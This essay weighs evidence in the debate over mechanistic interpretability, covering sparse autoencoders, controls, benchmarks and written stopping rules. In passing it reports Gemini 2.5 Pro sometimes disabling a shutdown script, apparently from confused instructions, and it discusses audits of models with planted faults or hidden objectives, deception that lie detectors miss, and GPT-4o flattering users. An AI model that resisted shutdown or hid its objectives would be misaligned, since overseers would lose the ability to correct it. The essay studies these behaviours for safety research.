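*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) also replies to Nanda, comparing the field to Venetian glassmaking during a transformation in the seventeenth century. But some of the best evidence for curiosity-driven research is in the pragmatic essay itself. Its leading example, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. According to the essay, Lindsey's team usually explores freely until it works out what is going on, and finds measurable tasks useful mainly as a final check. Nanda's team treats this as an exception that most researchers should not copy.

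### Is the field young or in crisis?

People often call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic, which in Kuhn's terms means that researchers have not yet agreed on basic ideas and methods. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) argues that the field has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. Scientists in those fields already believed that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that representations can overlap. They also already looked for whatever activates a neuron most, and disabled parts to see what changed.

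Sharkey sees two waves of research within this paradigm. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for meaning in single neurons, until neurons that respond to unrelated things made this difficult. Since 2022 they have relied on the idea of superposition and on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Sharkey thinks this second wave is now in crisis. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, features split into smaller ones when researchers enlarge the SAE, and it is unclear what it means for a feature to span several layers. He thinks the disappointing SAE results from Google DeepMind in March 2025 finally brought on the crisis. On this view, researchers should question the assumption that features are the basic units of a network but can keep the aim of reverse-engineering it.

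Sharkey's own group starts from the weights. In parameter decomposition, researchers write the full list of a network's weights, θ, as a sum

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + ... + θₙ

in which each θᵢ should be one mechanism. They look for mechanisms that are simple, and for a set in which the network needs as few as possible for any one input. If one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, removing it should not affect the answer to a sum. An SAE can miss a feature, but here the mechanisms must add up to the original weights, so none can be missing.

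A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* saw a gap in this. Researchers might explain many small mechanisms but be left with one large one they cannot explain, so the explanation would be incomplete even though the sum was complete. Adam Shai, another commenter, asked why decomposing weights is so different from decomposing activity. Sharkey answered that he had not called weight decomposition a new paradigm, and that a method designed to solve the second wave's problems would naturally resemble the second wave. He also says the method does not yet work well enough on large networks to be considered proven.

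Other readers thought the field has a paradigm, but a poor one, and wanted a term for this. One of them objected that Sharkey had left out older research on explainable AI, whose methods had already failed in similar ways.

Sharkey admits that his classification is partly subjective, and he doubts that it should change what anyone does. But it affects how much patience interpretability researchers can ask for. If the field's central ideas come from neuroscience, they have been in use for decades, and Sharkey himself says that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress. Neuroscientists could blame this on how hard it is to experiment on brains, but interpretability researchers have had easy access to artificial networks for years. Shai takes their limited progress as weak evidence that the framework itself is wrong.

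### What the disagreement is about

Gao and Nanda's team disagree less about the facts than the titles of their essays suggest. Gao writes that full understanding "might not even be possible", and Nanda's team says it might be possible. They differ mainly over whether finding clear circuits in small sparse models is a first step towards explaining large ordinary models, including the messy rules of thumb those models use.

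Time matters at least as much. Amodei hopes to succeed "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". Suppose two researchers agree that ambitious work would take ten years and has a 20 percent chance of success. One thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such powerful models will arrive sooner, and the other thinks the chance is 20 percent. The first should give the work a 4 percent chance of succeeding in time and the second 16 percent, even though they agree about neural networks.

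They also use different standards of success. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* describes how ambitious work could produce guarantees, such as certainty that a model is reporting its beliefs honestly, and identifies no way for pragmatic work to make as much difference. If success means producing such guarantees, the field has delivered almost nothing.

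Potts counts more results as successes, including improvements to AI models. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for examining an image network to find a better network. But his definition of interpretability also includes informal analysis of how networks behave. A field defined so broadly can hardly fail, so its successes are little evidence that anyone can reverse-engineer a whole network.

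Potts wrote in August 2025 that he had no success story for interpretability in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year came close to the kind of success story he wanted.

Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in interpretability, looks for success in two goals that could be met without a complete explanation of any large model. Its *Intentional design* presents interpretability as the key to steering what a model learns in training. In *On optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire hopes to extract new biology from Evo 2, a genomics model.

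Work continued in both directions in 2026. Supporters of the ambitious aim held a workshop on what statistical physics could contribute. Anthropic, whose chief executive made the most optimistic dated forecast, introduced NLAs. The researchers who built them call the part that writes the explanations "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". NLAs are closer to what Nanda's team recommends than to Olah's complete list of features, but Anthropic may not have changed its mind, since a company can pursue several approaches at once.

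Almost everyone in the debate wants several approaches to continue. Potts, for example, says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on hostile testing of its behaviour for now and make a serious long-term investment in interpretability. But none of the main essays specifies what share of researchers should work on the ambitious aim. Two people who both wanted that share to be 30 percent would write opposing essays if one thought it was currently 50 percent and the other thought it was 10.

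## What evidence should justify abandoning an interpretability approach?

Researchers can agree about the record of interpretability and still disagree about whether to give up, because few have said in advance what result would change their minds. The evidence they need also depends on whether they would give up a method such as the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the assumption behind it, or the aim of explaining whole networks.

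### The method, the assumption and the aim

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes a method from the research programmes that use it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example, attracted people who hoped to explain whole networks and people who only wanted a better detector for harmful requests. If SAEs work poorly, both groups lose a tool, but neither has to change its aim. Researchers have enough reason to drop a method once they know that a simpler one does the same jobs equally well.

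SAEs are based on the idea that features are directions in a network's internal activity. Their poor results are only weak evidence against this idea, because the linear probes and differences of averages that outperformed them also use directions. The results are stronger evidence against a second assumption behind SAEs, that a short, accurate list of directions is the list the network really uses.

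Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the assumption, that a direction best describes every concept, from a weak version, that this is true of only some concepts. The success of probes and steering supports the weak version. The strong version is probably false because some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two directions to describe. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the assumption as a useful approximation. They are also cautious about superposition, because neurons can respond to several unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

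Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the ion channels in the cell, and neither description is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a set of parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, two SAEs that find different features in the same model may both be useful, though neither would be enough for someone who needs a complete list.

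Failed methods begin to count against the aim they share when they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that full reverse-engineering is possible and, if it is, each method has a 30 percent chance of achieving it. One failure lowers the chance that it is possible to 62 percent, three lower it to 44 and six to 22. These figures hold only if the methods succeed or fail independently. Barez and colleagues describe five common kinds of sparse autoencoder, which differ in how they limit the number of active features. If all five fail because a short list of active features is the wrong way to describe a model's activations, they count as one failure.

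By this count the aim has failed about twice in ordinary networks, once with single neurons and once with SAE features. Researchers are still developing parameter decomposition and sparse models. The case against the aim would be much stronger if methods that start from a network's activity, methods that start from its weights and methods that start from its training all stopped improving at about the same point.

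### Beating a baseline

Researchers should choose the task before they compare a method with a baseline. If a useless method has a 5 percent chance of passing any one task by luck, researchers who try it on twenty tasks have a 64 percent chance of seeing it pass at least one.

Often the simplest method is to read what the model writes. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internal activity.

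Even a comparison that looks fair can mislead. *Pando* (2026) points out that an auditor with an interpretability tool may do better only because the tool led to better questions, so its benchmark gives the competing methods the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. When models explained their behaviour truthfully, prompting alone did at least as well as every method that used the model's internals.

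How well an approach seems to perform also depends on which methods it is compared with. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a tool that beat all earlier methods of looking inside a model on three tests of hidden knowledge. It matched or beat the best method that didn't look inside the model on only two of them. That method had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is".

A contest over known concepts is not a fair test, however, of a method for finding things nobody has thought of.

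### Passing a control

A control shows how high a method can score when it cannot have learned what its makers claim. Tests on random networks had already shown that SAE features can be easy to label in a network that has learned nothing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) instead kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to a random starting direction.

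| | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a city and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damning than they look, because the partly random SAEs had plenty of room to learn. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction that meets this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the target direction, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in the smaller model, which has 2,304 numbers in each layer's activity.

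SAEs with completely random directions are a better control. They matched ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts in at least one setting, but scored only about 0.6 at editing facts, compared with 0.73 for ordinary SAEs. A good detection score is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features, though a good editing score is still some evidence. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

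Researchers can also check the benchmarks they use to judge a method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial data with known features to compare 35 ordinary SAEs with three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one that is given the right answers. If a benchmark cannot rank the perfect SAE above the damaged ones, its results don't justify abandoning or keeping a method.

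### Finding a planted answer

A blinded exercise such as Anthropic's auditing game, in which auditors search a model for a planted fault, gives a success rate. But *AuditBench* (2026) notes that human auditors can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. AI auditors avoid this problem because researchers can start a fresh copy for every attempt. The exercise also requires a model that doesn't reveal the fault when asked.

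How a tool performs on one planted fault is weak evidence of how well it works in general. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor searched for biases in models with a medical theme. All three tools for looking inside the models helped the auditor find racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered its score on age bias by 0.21. Karvonen and colleagues add that results can depend heavily on how researchers plant the fault, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted faults will find natural ones. Success in such an exercise is a good reason to keep testing a method, but not to rely on it in a real audit.

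### Explaining more each year

The ambitious aim depends most directly on whether the unexplained part of a model's behaviour shrinks. Barez and colleagues describe a measure of how much performance survives when researchers replace part of a network with their account of it. The unexplained share is what remains:

(Lₑ − L₀) / (Lᵣ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the original network's average error in predicting text, Lₑ is the error after the replacement, and Lᵣ is the error when researchers remove the part. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the unexplained share is 0.4/8, or 5 percent.

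The trend is more informative than a single figure. Suppose each tenfold increase in effort lowers the share, from 40 percent to 20, then 10, then 5. Three more increases should bring it below 1 percent. But if the share falls from 40 percent to 25, then 20, then 18, more effort with the same method will probably never bring it near zero.

The measure needs a limit on how complicated an explanation can be, since a copy of the network would explain everything without making it easier to understand. It also needs a separate score for rare cases, because missing a rare feature adds almost nothing to the average error, even if that feature is the one an auditor most needs to find. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. The SAEs accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three of the four kinds found only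 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

Researchers can also make the share look small by choosing behaviour that is easy to explain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Progress on these tasks would support the ambitious aim much more if the same methods also explained more of what models do in long, varied work.

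### Predicting what nobody has seen

An explanation deserves the most credit when it leads to a correct prediction that people would not have made without it. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a testable explanation of a model's fault needs a stable cause inside the model, predictable effects when someone changes that cause, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current explanations lack at least one of these.

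In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on artificial tasks that more than one rule could solve perfectly, though the rules gave different answers on unfamiliar inputs. They examined each network's attention patterns, which show where it draws its information from. Using only the patterns on familiar inputs, they predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar ones.

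But when Li and colleagues disabled the parts of the network behind these patterns, they found that those parts sometimes worked against the rule the patterns predicted. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found the cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The patterns may also stop predicting the rule in a different network.

Prediction is close to what safety researchers want, which is to know how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested. If an interpretability method repeatedly fails to improve such predictions, people should stop using it for that purpose. Karvonen and colleagues found that three current tools did not improve predictions, though only for behaviour that researchers could also explain by editing the prompt.

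### Two weeks and one extension

Nanda's team has rules for deciding when to drop a project. Researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would make them believe they had moved closer to that goal. The team thinks its 2024 research on SAEs went much more slowly than it could have, because it measured progress by how low it could get the SAEs' reconstruction error with few active features instead of by proxy tasks. Nobody could say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would allow anyone to do.

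The team aims to know within two weeks whether an approach shows early signs of working, and to drop it if it doesn't. Researchers may explore without a task for a fixed period, but at the end they should try to show that what they learned helps with some proxy task. If they have found no such task but want to continue, they extend the period only once and set a time limit on the extension. The team advises them to discuss the decision with someone outside the project.

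These rules apply to projects and do not tell a field when to abandon an aim. Researchers who drop an approach after two weeks can try a different one on the same problem. If they publish what they dropped and why, and the approaches were different enough, the list may eventually provide evidence about whether to abandon the aim.

A weakness of the rules is that they let researchers choose the proxy task after seeing their results. This is reasonable for exploration, but someone who looks through enough tasks will find one that a useless insight seems to help with. Researchers should repeat the test on new examples before counting the result as a success.

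Researchers can also become good at the task without getting closer to the goal. The team's example is a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every careful deception. Changing the examples regularly and keeping some secret makes such gaming harder but does not prevent it.

A theory should not be judged only by its practical uses. Some defenders of basic research object to proxy tasks on these grounds, since Darwin would have failed until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops, and Einstein until somebody built an atomic bomb. But a proxy task can also test understanding. Einstein could calculate the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the shift of Mercury's orbit long before anyone had a use for relativity. In 1862 Darwin reasoned from an orchid with a nectar tube nearly a foot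 long that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue to match.

A test of understanding can take far too long for a two-week rule. Naturalists did not describe the moth Darwin predicted until 1903, and Clairaut needed months to finish his second approximation of the Moon's motion. Nanda's team accepts that some work needs longer periods, and says that researchers may decide to continue when a period ends if they still have ideas or see progress, but it objects to continuing without a decision.

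### Waiting with a deadline

Past cases seem to support patience partly because most late discoveries were still worth having. Astronomers waited nearly three centuries to detect stellar parallax, and the delay did not make its detection in 1838 less valuable. But if researchers want to explain neural networks so that people can keep powerful AI safe, an explanation that arrives after that AI may be worth much less.

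Suppose a sound programme succeeds at a rate of r a year, and powerful models arrive at a rate of h a year. The chance that the programme succeeds first is

r / (r + h)

If the programme would take 20 years on average to succeed and the models would take five on average to arrive, both at constant rates (0.05 and 0.2 per year), the programme has a 20 percent chance of succeeding before the models arrive. Without that deadline, it would succeed eventually. It can therefore be right to move most people to faster work even if everyone is sure that the slow programme would succeed given enough time.

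The deadline is uncertain, however, and a late explanation would probably still have some value. Both are reasons to keep a few people on slower work. A short deadline also counts against any pragmatic project that would take as long as that work.

AI systems that do research could shorten the wait. If they made interpretability research five times faster and changed nothing else, the chance in the example would rise from 20 to 56 percent. But if they also sped up AI development fivefold, it would stay at 20 percent. Automation therefore helps the ambitious aim only to the extent that it speeds up interpretability more than AI development.

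Automation could make interpretability methods easier to test before it produces an explanation of a large model. AI auditors can already repeat a blinded exercise hundreds of times. But automated researchers will also try thousands of variations on a method, and some will score well because of flaws in a test. If more of the research will be automated, people have good reason to work on controls and on models with known faults now, and to leave hand-labelling features for later.

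### A stopping rule in writing

A written stopping rule has six parts: a claim, a test, a threshold, a date, a judge, and a plan for the people and tools. The rules below are examples. The one for SAEs tests their best remaining use, finding faults that nobody has described in advance.

| | SAEs for finding unknown faults | Full reverse-engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | SAEs help auditors find faults that simpler tools miss | Researchers can explain a growing share of what ordinary language models do |
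| Test | AI auditors examine 200 copies of a model, each with a different planted fault | Researchers replace parts of three fixed models, each about ten times larger than the last, with their explanations |
| Threshold | Success rises by at least 10 percentage points | The unexplained share halves in the smallest model and falls by a quarter in the next, on both common and rare cases |
| Date | 30 September 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
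| Judge | A group that builds neither SAEs nor a competing tool | A panel that a supporter and a critic choose together |
| If it fails | No new money to develop SAEs for audits | Funding for a small group only |

For the SAE test, an outside group uses several training methods to plant the faults. Every auditor has the same computing budget and may give one answer per model. One set of auditors has only simpler tools, including prompts and probes. A second set has those tools and an ordinary SAE, and a third has those tools and an SAE with random directions. No auditor sees the data that produced the faults, and the SAEs' training text does not mention the faults. Otherwise auditors could succeed by using an SAE to search for suspicious documents, as may have happened in Anthropic's experiment on a model with a hidden objective.

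The ordinary SAE passes if auditors using it beat both of the other sets by 10 percentage points. Suppose the simpler tools find 30 percent of the faults. A useless SAE would pass less than 2 percent of the time, while one that raised the share of faults found to 50 percent would pass at least 96 percent of the time. Someone who began 40 percent confident that SAEs help this much, and 60 percent confident that they are useless, should be less than 3 percent confident that they help after a failure.

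An SAE that raised the success rate by only five points would usually fall short of the threshold. The threshold is partly a judgement about what training an SAE is worth, and Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds like this can be arbitrary. Setting one in advance at least stops either side from adjusting it to suit the results.

The judge may extend the date once, by three months, and only if they find a fault in the test before anyone has seen the scores. The judge should be an outsider because people tend to favour their own earlier choices. Staff would also have a strong motive to hide bad results if a failed test meant losing their jobs, so the funder guarantees their salaries for nine months while they move to other projects.

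After a failure, the group publishes the SAEs, the code and all the audits, and one or two people keep the tools working. The funder reconsiders if a new kind of SAE passes the test on fresh models. After a success, funding continues for two years, and the next test uses faults that arose naturally.

### The verdicts so far

SAEs have already been tested fairly on two other jobs, detecting known concepts and steering a model. Several research groups gave them tasks that should have suited them, and simpler methods usually did as well or better. This evidence is strong enough that funders should not pay for more SAEs for these jobs unless a new kind first beats the simpler methods. Researchers could have reached this conclusion sooner, since they had probes in 2023 and could have run small versions of the comparison in early 2024.

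There is strong evidence that readable labels and accurate reconstruction do not show that an SAE has found the network's own features, but much weaker evidence that SAEs can never find them. In the easiest of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests, where all features were equally common, one kind of SAE found 99.9 percent of them while the other three found almost none. How researchers train an SAE can therefore matter a great deal, though real networks are not as simple as this test.

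Nobody has run the full test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find unknown faults. The results so far are discouraging, because SAEs did not reliably help AI auditors find a hidden motive when the auditors had no access to the training data. These results justify limiting the work to a small group and setting a date to decide whether to continue, but not yet stopping completely.

Nobody has yet made the measurements needed to test full reverse-engineering, so it has not failed that test. But it is already clear that companies should not count on a complete explanation when they decide whether to release a leading model in the next few years. The clearest explanations are of small, specially trained networks, and explanations of commercial models cover only part of how they process selected prompts.

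The evidence does not show that the aim is impossible. If the unexplained share in ordinary models stopped shrinking under several methods, researchers who now hope for a breakthrough would have a good reason to leave the aim to a handful of people. If the share kept halving, critics would have to explain why they expect that to stop. Anyone who finds the 2028 threshold too strict or too lenient can propose another now, before anyone knows the result.
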